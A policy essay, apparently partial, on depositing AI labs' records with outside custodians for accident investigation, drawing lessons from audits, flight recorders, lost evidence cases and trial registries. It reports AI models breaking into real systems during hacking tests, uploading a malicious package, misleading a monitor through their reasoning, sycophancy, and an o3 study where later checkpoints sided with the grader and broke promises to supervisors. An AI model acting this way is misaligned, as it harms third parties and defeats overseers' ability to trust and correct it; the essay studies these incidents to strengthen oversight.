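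With records like these, an investigator could answer some of the questions from the invented case without a subpoena. They could search the training data for the safety test's questions, then run the test on successive checkpoints to see when the model's score rose. Storage and file formats evidently don't make it impossible to publish such records.

However, these projects work on a much smaller scale than frontier developers. The largest Olmo 3 model, released in November 2025, has 32 billion parameters and trained on about six trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, or roughly 1% of the threshold for a frontier developer. Neither project depends on selling its models, so they don't lose much revenue by publishing their methods. A commercial lab would also worry that publishing its training data would help copyright owners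 sue it. OLMo and Marin show that researchers can work in the open, but they provide little evidence about whether a company could do so with a model capable of serious cyberattacks.

### Captured or overwhelmed auditors

Arthur Andersen audited Enron badly despite having standing access to the company. Its staff worked from permanent offices in Enron's headquarters, yet the firm approved accounts that hid large debts. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing.

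The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding. They could lose their licences if a model they had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless they had identified the problem and the developer had ignored their advice. But each developer would still choose its own verifier and presumably pay it. The market would have only about five customers, so a verifier could hardly afford to lose one. The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so a careless verifier would face less legal risk than a careless accounting firm does.

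Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, consider auditors who work inside the company and report directly to its board. This arrangement makes leaks of sensitive information less likely but the auditors' independence more doubtful. They also warn that findings about a model go out of date quickly as people discover new ways around its safeguards. They cite an estimate that major model releases come about 110 days apart. If one lab released models at that rate, a yearly audit would have to cover about three models, some of them months after release.

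Auditors may also have too much to read. The investigators of the July intrusion spent about $308 in model time per transcript. At that rate, reading the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed would cost about $43 million. The July transcripts were unusually long, and a quick automated scan would be far cheaper, so auditors would probably scan everything and study a small sample closely. Small random samples often miss rare events, though. If each of the three incidents Anthropic found had occurred in only one run, a 1% random sample would have had only about a 3% chance of including any of them.

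The government could be overwhelmed too. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes the Commerce Department's existing AI centre, CAISI, as short of resources and talent, and expresses doubt that a new office in the same department would do better.

### Having the auditor certify the deposit

A custodian can check that deposited files are intact but has little chance of discovering what the lab left out. An auditor with access to the lab's systems and staff could do that in four steps:

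1. The lab sends its records to the custodian and publishes their fingerprints and the number of files.
2. The auditor picks files at random from the lab's own systems, without relying on the lab's list, and checks that each one that should be in the archive is there.
3. The auditor asks the people involved in each major decision which documents mattered, and looks for those as well.
4. The auditor signs a certificate listing what it checked, what was missing and what the lab refused to show, and sends it directly to the custodian.

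If the lab had left out 3% of the files it should have deposited, a random check of 100 files would find at least one omission about 95% of the time, but it would have only a 1% chance of finding a single missing memo among 10,000 files. The interviews are therefore essential. In the invented case, the memo's author could tell the auditor about it before the release, and the auditor could refuse to certify the deposit until the memo was in the archive.

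The archive would also make it easier to hold auditors to account. If the certificate included the fingerprint of every file the auditor had read, investigators could later determine whether the auditor had seen the 52% and said nothing. An auditor who expected this scrutiny would have a stronger reason to object at the time. The auditor should not hold the only outside copy, since Arthur Andersen destroyed records of its work for Enron.

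The July text of the FRONTIER Act could accommodate this arrangement if Congress required verifiers to deposit their supporting materials with a custodian. Illinois could let developers keep banning auditors from making copies, because the developers themselves would send the files to the custodian. The state would only have to require the deposit and guarantee auditors the right to record fingerprints.

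## Would the evidence survive without an advance deposit? Lessons from flight recorders

A deposit is worth making only if investigators would otherwise lack some of the evidence in it. Critics of escrow expect a lab to keep most of the important records anyway, because its engineers need the logs and its lawyers fear the penalties for destroying them. Supporters expect records to go missing, be altered, or remain undiscovered on a server that the lab says it has searched. Some records may also never be created, and escrow would not help in that case.

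Too few AI accidents have been investigated to settle this question. Airliners have carried flight recorders for more than sixty years, and investigators have published detailed accounts of what was missing when they needed it.

### How flight recorders work

An airliner carries two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements from the aircraft's systems. US rules list 88 of them for airliners built since August 2002, including airspeed, altitude, heading and the positions of the controls, and set how often the recorder must sample each one. The cockpit voice recorder records the pilots' conversation and radio calls, along with engine noise, warnings and the clicks of switches, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026).

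Flight recorders run without anyone on board deciding what to record. The voice recorder starts when the aircraft powers up and runs until the power goes off or someone disables it. When its memory is full, it records over the oldest sound. The voice recorder and the flight data recorder each keep their memory in an armoured case designed to survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C.

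After a serious accident in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes the recorders to its own laboratory. The NTSB is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, and it cannot write safety rules or fine anyone. It often criticises the FAA as well as the companies involved.

Federal law restricts who can obtain the evidence and how they can use it. The NTSB may not release a cockpit recording to the public, although it publishes the relevant parts of a transcript. People suing over a crash can obtain the recording only if a judge reviews it privately and decides they cannot have a fair trial without it. They can use the factual reports written by NTSB investigators as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but not the agency's final report. The FAA may not use a voice recording to fine a pilot or take away a licence.

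Flight recorders are a better precedent for automatic recording than for depositing records in advance. The recorder travels on the airline's own aircraft, and there is normally no outside copy before an accident. According to the FAA's rule, the owner gets the unit back after an investigation and may then use the data as it likes. The system relies on a fixed list of signals, a box that is hard to tamper with and an investigator who has the right to take it away, rather than on escrow.

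### Recordings lost on a two-hour loop

Until recently, US rules required cockpit voice recorders to keep only the last two hours. That is usually enough after a crash, because the crash cuts the power and stops the recording. After a near miss, the aircraft lands normally and the recorder keeps running, so it overwrites the evidence two hours later.

In July 2017 an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway. The plane came down to 100 feet and passed over two others before climbing away. By the time Air Canada's officials understood how serious this was, the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten its recording of the approach. The NTSB still identified several safety problems, but it had no direct evidence of what the pilots had seen or said as they made the mistake.

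In 2002, the NTSB asked for airlines to switch off the recorder as soon as a flight with a reportable event ended. In response, the FAA advised airlines to add this step to their checklists. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) lists 22 investigations since October 2018 that were hampered because a recorder had overwritten the relevant audio. Ten of them concerned runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be. The NTSB learned of three of those incursions late.

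A longer recording loop is a more reliable fix because it does not depend on a tired crew remembering to pull a circuit breaker. European rules have required 25-hour recorders on large new aircraft since 2021. The NTSB recommended the same in 2018, Congress ordered it in 2024 for airliners built from May 2025, and the FAA extended it to other new aircraft in February 2026. Airlines have until May 2030 to replace the recorders on older planes. The FAA estimated that a 25-hour recorder costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one, or about $70 million for all new aircraft over 20 years, so cost can hardly explain why the change took more than seven years.

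An AI lab's servers also keep running after an incident. OpenAI learned only nine days after the break-in began that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so a 25-hour loop would have erased the start. But a lab can prevent overwriting by keeping recordings longer on its own machines. The lost cockpit recordings are therefore at least as strong an argument for fixed retention periods as for escrow.

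### The door plug that nobody recorded opening

On January 5, 2024, a panel plugging an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

Nobody cut the power to the voice recorder in time, so the recording of the emergency was lost. The NTSB blamed the airline's procedures for the loss. It had wanted to use the recording to find out why the captain and a flight attendant could not hear each other over the interphone, and whether the equipment, procedures or training needed to change.

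Despite the loss, the NTSB found out why the plug came off. Four bolts should have held it in place, but the bolt holes had none of the damage that bolts would have left if they had been there when the plug moved. A photograph supplied by Boeing showed the plug closed with the hardware missing. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug in September 2023 to reach faulty rivets, and someone had closed it without the bolts.

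Boeing's rules required a removal record whenever anyone disturbed a part that inspectors had already accepted. That record would have prompted workers to refit the bolts and an inspector to check them. Nobody created one when the plug was opened, and none of the door team on duty at the time said they knew who had opened it. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, told senators in March 2024 that Boeing had found no records of the work and that its security system had overwritten the factory video.

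Boeing's instruction for making removal records was more than 50 pages long and had more text on exceptions than on when a record was necessary. The company had revised it 11 times in ten years. A lab that asks busy staff to decide whether a conversation counts as a "risk deliberation" should expect similar results.

If Boeing had sent all its factory records to a custodian every night, investigators would still have found no record of the plug's removal. But comparing the records might have exposed the gap. Boeing had documented the rivet repair, and workers could not reach the rivets without opening the plug, so an auditor who looked for the matching removal record would have noticed it was missing. The plane was still at the factory, so an inspector could have checked the bolts.

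An AI developer is more like the factory than the cockpit. The flight recorders covered the flight, but the mistake that caused the accident happened almost four months earlier in the factory, where the work was recorded only if someone remembered to do it. A lab's decisions about training and release can likewise come months before any harm.

### Crash data on Tesla's servers

In April 2019, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, bent down to look for his phone and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

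The car had recorded what its cameras and software detected. According to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, it uploaded this "collision snapshot" to Tesla immediately after the crash, received confirmation and marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued. When their lawyers asked for the data in May 2023, Tesla searched its servers under two identifiers, found some video and logs but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one.

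The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computer. The plaintiffs obtained it in August 2024, and that October a hacker working for them found the snapshot within minutes on a copy of its memory, along with proof that Tesla had received it. Tesla then acknowledged that it had held the data from the beginning. By then, five and a half years had passed since the crash and 17 months since the request.

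The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding and trying to destroy the evidence. In the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent but that there was too little evidence of intent. She refused to decide the case against the company but made it pay the plaintiffs' expenses from the delay. A Tesla software manager testified that someone had probably acted to delete the company's central copy, according to Thadani and Siddiqui, but Bloom wrote that the data had been on Tesla's servers all along.

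In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against it. Tesla (2025) argued in a motion for a new trial that the plaintiffs had made the trial about a cover-up, even though the data had survived and their experts had learned a great deal from it. The company's lawyer said the snapshot helped Tesla because it showed that an attentive driver could have stopped. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla has appealed.

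The plaintiffs had the evidence because the police had kept a damaged computer for five years and a hacker knew how to read it. The same hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a car that crashed today. Supporters of the present rule can point out that the plaintiffs had the evidence before trial and that Tesla faced consequences for its mistake, but an outside custodian with a copy and its own index could have answered the request in days, whether Tesla's failure was careless or deliberate.

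Another Florida lawsuit involved records more like a lab's evaluation results. A state judge ordered Tesla in September 2023, and again that November, to produce internal testing documents. According to CleanTechnica (2025), Tesla handed over 123,000 pages in July 2025, 22 months after the first order. That October the judge found that the company had wilfully or deliberately disregarded both orders. The records had survived, so a retention rule would have made no difference, but a deposit would have let the court get them from someone else.

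### A copy that nobody could open

Theranos, a start-up that claimed it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood, kept its patients' results in a laboratory database. In 2018, federal prosecutors pursuing the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, for fraud demanded a copy. The company's outside lawyers sent the copy and a password but, according to Gibbons Law Alert, did not mention that opening it also required a private encryption key. Within days Theranos dismantled the original system and destroyed the key with it. Logikcull's *Theranos Trial Kicks Off* quotes employees warning that this would happen, because the key was stored on the disks the company was taking apart.

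Prosecutors tried to open the copy that September and October and failed. According to the law firm Sidley's summary of the court's findings, they learned in March 2019 that the original was gone, and only in late 2020 that the copy was encrypted and nobody had the key. Law & Crime reported that each side then claimed the missing data would have supported its case. Holmes asked the judge to exclude evidence about the accuracy of the tests because the government had failed to preserve the database. The judge refused because the government had never really possessed it and had played no part in dismantling the original, according to an order quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Motion to Suppress Evidence Denied for Theranos Defendant* (2021).

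In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges concerning patients. The database would have been most relevant to those charges, though nobody can know whether it would have changed the verdict.

The prosecutors in the Theranos case had a copy in outside hands, as escrow is supposed to provide, but they couldn't use it without the key. If an independent technician had tried to open the copy on the day it arrived, while the original was still running, Theranos could have supplied the key. If a custodian never tests a deposit, investigators could find out that it is unusable only after an accident, when the lab might no longer have a working original.

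### Why these cases cannot give a rate of loss

Companies also keep damaging evidence and disclose it. OpenAI published the warnings it had missed in May and June 2026. Anthropic found three incidents of its own by reviewing old test runs, which it could do only because it had kept them. Boeing voluntarily told the FAA about nine problems involving its removal procedure between 2018 and 2023, while the FAA's own compliance actions covered seven.

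Each of these disclosures followed some outside prompt or incentive. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion when OpenAI came forward, and Anthropic's review came afterward. The FAA promises not to punish a company that promptly reports a violation and fixes it. Still, the disclosures show that companies don't always lose or hide information that could embarrass them.

Comparing the failures with the disclosures can't reliably show how often evidence is lost, because some losses may never be discovered. The missing removal record for the Alaska plug was not among Boeing's nine disclosures or the FAA's seven actions. It came to light because the plug fell off. If someone had happened to refit the bolts, the plane would have flown safely and probably nobody would have counted the lost record. Google's deleted chats became known because a determined opponent in a lawsuit looked for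 them.

Suppose 100 investigations each lack one important memo, and the investigators notice the gap in only five. The published record will contain five losses, and the other 95 investigations will look complete. The published record can also overstate how often files are lost, because a lost file is more likely to make the news than a routine, complete handover.

The NTSB's 22 cases come closest to a proper count, because investigators expect an airliner to have a voice recording and notice when it is missing. Nobody has an equivalent expectation about an AI lab's memos. Even the NTSB list, though, leaves out how many investigations in the same years had a usable recording.

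The cases show that important evidence does get lost or withheld, including at large companies with good lawyers, but not that this happens often. They also provide little support for the fear that records will be altered, which is one reason for escrow. No court or investigator in these cases found that someone had altered a record.

### What an AI flight recorder could capture

A flight recorder captures signals from a list that regulators wrote before the flight, whereas a lab would have to decide which documents to deposit. The more of that selection can be automated, the better the comparison holds.

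| Record | What software could capture | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and tasks | A fingerprint of each file or task as the training program loads it | Why staff included it |
| Checkpoints | Each saved copy, with its date and code version | Copies that staff make outside the system |
| Safety tests | The start, settings, transcript and score of each run | Runs on machines outside the system |
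| Agents' activity | Commands, tool calls and network connections | Activity by an agent that has disabled or deceived the logger |
| Security alerts | The alert, who closed it and when | Why they closed it |
| Release decisions | The sign-off and the attached documents | Spoken arguments and objections that nobody wrote down |

In the invented case, such a recorder would have captured all three scores and the checkpoint behind each without anyone deciding to keep them, but not the manager's reason for overriding the memo. In the July incident, it would have shown who closed the June 27 alert, but not why.

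Cockpit microphones capture some of the pilots' reasoning. This works because two pilots make their decisions aloud in one small room, usually within a few hours of any accident. A decision to release a model may involve dozens of people over several months. To capture the reasoning behind it, a lab would have to record every meeting and message during that time and keep the recordings for years. Its staff would also have nothing like the legal protection pilots have.

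Someone would also have to write the list of what labs must record. The first US flight data recorders, in the late 1950s, captured only five measurements, and regulators added more as accidents showed what was missing. An early list for AI would not have named the agents' message board, but a requirement to log everything a lab's agents sent over the network would have captured the messages anyway. A list of basic signals would probably stay useful longer than a list of document types.

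Published calls for an AI flight recorder mostly propose something other than a recorder. *AI needs the equivalent of the 'black box' in aviation* (Murdick and Vogel, 2025) calls for a "flight data recorder" for AI systems but does not list any signals to record. Its proposals are a national programme to teach people about AI and an incident reporting system, with mandatory reports for high-risk cases and confidential reporting without punishment for others. Aviation has reporting systems like these too, but they work separately from the recorders, and a report contains only what its author knew and chose to include.

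A proposal by Gregory Falco of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues is closer to a real recorder. *Time for Black-Box Recorders in Vehicles and Robots?* (McKendrick, 2022) describes their plan for independent audits of automated systems, covering risk assessments before use, a trail of what the system did, and compliance with local rules. The trail would include black boxes in self-driving cars and robots, and the same argument extends to drones, robot lawnmowers and medical devices. Software can capture nearly all of this automatically, so the comparison with aircraft is good. But the box would record a product in use, so it could show that a car failed to brake for a pedestrian, but not which tests the manufacturer had run or who had decided that the results were good enough.

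The Tesla in Key Largo already did much of what such a recorder would do. It captured the crash and sent the data to the manufacturer before the police arrived. The victims' lawyers still had to wait, because Tesla did not find its copy and nobody had read the one in police storage. A rule for AI recorders would therefore have to specify who receives the data as well as what the machine records.

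## Could investigators reconstruct a lab's decision from the archive?

Critics of escrow doubt that investigators could explain an accident even if the lab had deposited every record it should have and the custodian could open all of them. Investigators might see every command an agent typed without learning why it typed them, and a signature on a release form does not show what the signer understood. Supporters reply that accident investigators rarely get a full explanation, and that an archive is worth having if it lets them rule out most of the wrong explanations.

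The answer depends on whether investigators want to know what the system did, how training made it behave that way, or what the developer knew when it decided to go ahead.

### Which records answer which question

Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, list the traces an AI system leaves at each stage of its life, from planning and data collection to everyday use, and judge which questions forensic investigators could answer with each kind of trace. Established techniques are enough to find out what actions an AI took, when it first behaved abnormally and who in the company was accountable. Investigators would need new techniques to work out how training data shaped a model, or to tell from its parameters what it can do.

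Staeves and colleagues therefore advise investigators to start with documents, audit results and version histories, and often to examine the model itself only as a last resort. They applied their list to the NTSB's investigation of a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Most of the 30 AI-related records they found in the public files were policies, procedures and other documents about how Uber ran its programme.

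*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep every input and output of the model and of the software around it, the model's written reasoning, its exact version and settings, and a log of changes to its training. It also recommends recording the state of each tool before, during and after an agent uses it. A user's prompt mainly helps explain the circumstances of an incident, whereas the model's reasoning and actions may also point to a flaw in its design or an error of judgement.

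Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank these records by how quickly they disappear. The contents of the chips' memory go first, followed by the full text the model received, including any documents the software fetched for it. Checkpoints and training data last longest. The short-lived records survive only if software saves them at the time, so a rule requiring developers to deposit them would also have to require developers to log them. The long-lived records usually stay with the developer, where victims and regulators cannot reach them.

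Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the problem with a hypothetical AI assistant that steers a financial firm's clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer can trace the behaviour to poisoned training data with high confidence, but a regulator who sees only the outputs cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in something it read. A full deposit would let the regulator see roughly what the developer sees.

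| What investigators want to know | Records they need | Strength of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What the system did | Transcripts with tool calls and results, network logs, exact model version | Strong if the logs are complete and the agent could not edit them |
| Why it acted that way at the time | Written reasoning, original settings, a model they can run | Moderate, because written reasoning can mislead and replays vary |
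| When the behaviour appeared in training | Several checkpoints from the run | Moderate, and only to within the gap between checkpoints |
| Which data or tasks produced it | Manifest, training tasks, scoring code, change log, optimizer state | Weak without new training experiments |
| What information the developer had | Test results, alerts, memos, logs of who opened them | Strong for anything in writing |
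| Why people decided as they did | Signed reasons, objections, messages, testimony | Weak if they decided in conversation |

### What Anthropic found in its stored test runs

Anthropic's search of its own files is the best test so far of what investigators can learn from stored transcripts. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the search on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and had identified three incidents by the next day. In six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had noticed anything, so without the transcripts the incidents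 might never have been discovered. A small sample would probably have missed two of the three incidents, because each of those occurred in only one run.

Anthropic had all the files, but its search still missed an incident. The AI agents it relied on for the search overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR to review. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's machine after failing to abort an exercise it could no longer complete.

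Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This wider search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in total, and nothing else as serious.

Anthropic discovered the gap because an outsider was about to read the transcripts. A lab that had to deposit its transcripts would need to inventory them routinely and might notice a missing set sooner.

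The January incident also shows how long a lab needs to keep test transcripts. Nobody noticed it for about seven months, so a 90-day deletion schedule would have erased the evidence. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete activity logs for a limited default period, as some developers already do for customers' data, and extending it if an investigation needs them. That makes sense for private conversations, but a lab cannot extend the period for a test incident it has not noticed.

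### Replaying the incidents

The transcripts showed what the models had done, but Anthropic misjudged why. In July it reported that Claude had believed the real systems were part of a simulation. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (making the model behave as its developer intends). In September, after studying the same transcripts more closely and replaying parts of them, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude had said.

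To replay a run, researchers give the model the saved transcript up to a chosen moment and let it continue. They can repeat this many times, edit the transcript first, or stop and ask the model a question.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. When researchers later showed the model its tool results one at a time, it judged that 79% came from real systems, though it had clearly labelled only about 1% as real during the run.

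Anthropic also edited the transcript just before the model committed to the upload, adding evidence that the internet was real. The model then said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. A sincere belief that it was in a simulation therefore cannot fully explain its behavior. But when an added line stated outright that the model was dealing with a live host on the public internet, it abandoned its original route to the upload in every replay.

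Replays also changed Anthropic's view of an unreleased research model. In July Anthropic had taken some comfort that this model recognised a real company and stopped attacking it. When researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, which nobody could have learned from the transcript alone. It might have stopped later in the other attempts, but Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been lucky.

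Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company's website, and the replays suggested a cause engineers could act on. The model engaged with the site in about 69% of replays, and in about 67% when researchers added evidence that the company was real. When they added a notice that access was not permitted, the rate fell to about 23%, and the model mostly limited itself to reading.

Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity, but the results were weaker. One of its tools turns this activity into text. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the text indicated that the environment was real. But the text is sometimes fabricated, and Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive on its own.

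### Why a replay is not a recording

A model's output is partly random, so investigators who replay a moment can learn how often a behaviour occurs, but not whether it had to occur. If a model stops in 5.5% of attempts, investigators have a 57% chance of never seeing it stop in ten replays, and a 6% chance in fifty. Saving the random seed and software version helps, but only until someone edits the transcript or the model's output diverges from the original.

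After that, investigators have no recorded replies from the outside world to give the model. They couldn't safely collect real ones either, because PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour and no investigator could let a model attack the same companies again. Anthropic had another Claude model invent the missing replies, and these may have been unrealistic. The harmful actions already in a transcript may also have encouraged the model being tested to continue.

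Starting from scratch creates a different problem, because the model may recognize that the situation is fake. Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. In every harmful run, the model correctly described the situation as fake in some way, so the result is a poor guide to how often it would do such things on the real internet.

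A model's reasoning can also mislead an AI that investigators use to read its transcripts. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's reasoning, which persuaded it that nothing was real, and about 50% when it couldn't. Investigators should have the AI read each transcript both with and without the reasoning.

### What saved checkpoints add

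Investigators can replay an incident with one saved model, but they need several to find out when a behaviour appeared in training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research compared four checkpoints from one run of OpenAI's o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The team wanted to know whether o3 was learning to please its grader, the automated process that scores its work, instead of its users or developers.

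That is hard to see from ordinary behaviour, because the two aims lead to the same actions whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore put them in conflict:

1. They made two copies of a checkpoint and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred a certain style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences.
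2. They gave both copies the same coding tasks, without stating either preference.
3. They compared how often the two copies used the style. If a copy used it more when the grader supposedly liked it, the model was siding with the grader.

They repeated this for three style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and for every pairing of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law), which required training 36 copies of each checkpoint. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. The balance between the other authorities changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to whatever it read.

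A separate test of honesty had the model promise a supervisor not to use a particular tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Changing what the model believed about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and about 68 late in training.

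The evidence comes from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks but mixed on the other two. Training on invented documents might also have changed the copies in unintended ways. Still, the researchers could not have run the experiment if OpenAI had kept only the finished model, or if they had been allowed to prompt the checkpoints but not train copies.

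Højmark and colleagues could show that something had changed between the checkpoints, but not which tasks or rewards caused the change. To find that out, someone has to retrain from a saved checkpoint with one thing changed. Anthropic tried this from a point midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, adding tasks that taught the model to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. It then scored how badly each version explained away inconvenient evidence, from 1 to 10, with lower scores being better. The average was 5.2 at the starting point, 2.8 after training with the extra tasks and 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

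So the extra tasks probably helped, but Anthropic could not find a single root cause of the behaviour, even with all its own records, models and staff. OpenAI had similar trouble explaining why an April 2025 update made its GPT-4o model flatter users. Ezell and colleagues recount that the company could only hypothesize that changes which had looked beneficial individually had combined badly. Outside investigators with an archive are unlikely to do better with present methods.

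### Reconstructing a decision to release

Anthropic's review also describes the kind of release decision an archive should help explain. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only the first version's training included early examples of the tasks that teach a model to respect limits. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the extra tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic released the second version and now thinks it was a mistake to leave out the tasks.

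With a good archive, investigators could check much of this account. They could see whether earlier runs had varied that much, test both versions again and look for objections from staff. They would also find that the second version had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, so they could not attribute a difference between the two to the missing tasks alone.

Investigators could learn from the files how heavily the people in charge had weighed usability against safety only if someone had written it down. Otherwise, they would have to ask those people, though the scores and objections would let them ask much more precise questions.

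### Applying the archive to the invented case

If the lab in the invented case, with its scores of 31%, 44% and 52%, had made all the deposits in the complete design, investigators could make progress on almost all of their questions but fully answer only a few.

| Question | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Did all three runs use the same checkpoint, and did the lab release it? | Settled | Fingerprints identify each one, provided the deposit includes the compressed version users received |
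| What changed between the runs? | Settled | The transcripts and settings show the prompts, tools, time limits and scoring |
| Did the lab leave out other runs? | Narrowed | The count exposes missing files, but not tests on another machine |
| Did it choose to report an average before it saw the 52%? | Narrowed | The dated test plan shows what staff wrote, but not what they had agreed aloud |
| Did the training data include the test's questions or teach the capability? | Narrowed | A search can find exact copies, but the effect of other material is hard to trace |
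| What did the memo argue? | Settled | The archive contains the text |
| Who read the memo, and why did the manager override it? | Narrowed | Access logs show who opened it, but the manager may never have written down the reason |
| Did the people who approved the release see all three scores? | Narrowed | The decision file shows what they received, but not what they read |
| What did the lab learn after release, and what did it change? | Narrowed | Later tests, alerts and model versions show part of this |
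| Would the harm have happened without the capability? | Open | The answer depends on what the user did and what else was available to them |

The checkpoints would be most useful for explaining the rise in the scores. If the lab had used different checkpoints for the first and third runs, investigators could test the first checkpoint with the prompts, tools and time limit from the third run. A score of about 52% would suggest that the testers had become better at drawing out an ability the model already had. A score of about 31% would suggest that training had changed the model. A score in between might mean that both explanations were partly right, and investigators would need more runs.

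### A minimum useful deposit

A much smaller archive than the complete design could answer most of these questions. Anthropic found all four incidents by searching transcripts, and it corrected its explanation partly by replaying them. Højmark and colleagues used four checkpoints, not 200. A useful minimum would include:

- The full transcript of every safety test and of every agent run that triggered an alert, with the prompts, reasoning, tool results, settings and model fingerprint.
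- A list of every place where the lab stores such transcripts, so that a search does not miss a whole set.
- The parameters of every model the lab tests for a release decision, releases or uses widely inside the company, with the software needed to run them.
- About four more checkpoints spread across training, one of them with its optimizer state.
- The data manifest, training tasks and scoring code, with a dated log of what staff added or removed and why.
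- A file for each release decision, containing the test plan, every score, any objections, the signed reasons and a log of who opened it.
- Every safety or security alert, with the name of the person who closed it and the reason.

For a trillion-parameter model, one finished version and four checkpoints, including one optimizer state, would take up 22 terabytes. The lab could keep the training data under a fixed retention rule instead of depositing it. Investigators would need the data to search for the test's questions, and they could use the fingerprints in the manifest to check that nobody had altered it. The deposit could also leave out ordinary chat and most checkpoints.

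If lawmakers wanted a still smaller deposit, they should first drop the extra checkpoints, which mainly help with questions about training, the ones present methods answer least well. They should keep the tested and released models, because investigators can use them to replay an incident without understanding their parameters. Without those models, Anthropic would have had much less reason to doubt its first explanation. Staeves and colleagues often treat the model as a last resort, but their advice is sound for a different task, reading a model's intentions from its parameters.

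## Can a lab game the deposit? Lessons from clinical trial registries

Critics of escrow expect a lab to fill the archive with records that make the lab look careful. The lab decides which tests to run, what to write down and what to call a safety test. After an accident, its lawyers could point to thousands of files, and the public might trust the lab more than if there had been no archive. Supporters think the lab would lose most of this freedom if it had to register each test before running it, because a registered test with no result is easy to notice.

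Medical researchers have worked under similar rules for about twenty years. Before that, drug companies and universities could publish only the trials that went well, which made treatments look better than they were.

### How trial registration works

The editors of leading medical journals acted on trial registration before Congress did. In September 2004 they announced that they would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient (De Angelis, Drazen et al., 2005, *Update on Trials Registration*). The rule covered trials that began enrolling after July 1, 2005. The editors could not fine anyone, but researchers badly wanted to publish in their journals.

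In 2007 Congress made registration and reporting a legal duty for many trials of drugs and medical devices. The US health department, HHS, took another decade to settle the details, in a regulation that took effect in January 2017. Its 2020 edition, HHS's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2020), requires a trial's sponsor to do the following:

1. Within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, the sponsor registers the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database. The entry gives the planned number of patients, who may take part, and the primary outcome, which is the main thing the trial will measure, with the method and timing of the measurement.
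2. If the trial stops early, the sponsor briefly explains why.
3. Within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome, the sponsor submits the results for it, along with deaths and other serious harms. Results for secondary outcomes can follow later if the researchers are still collecting them.
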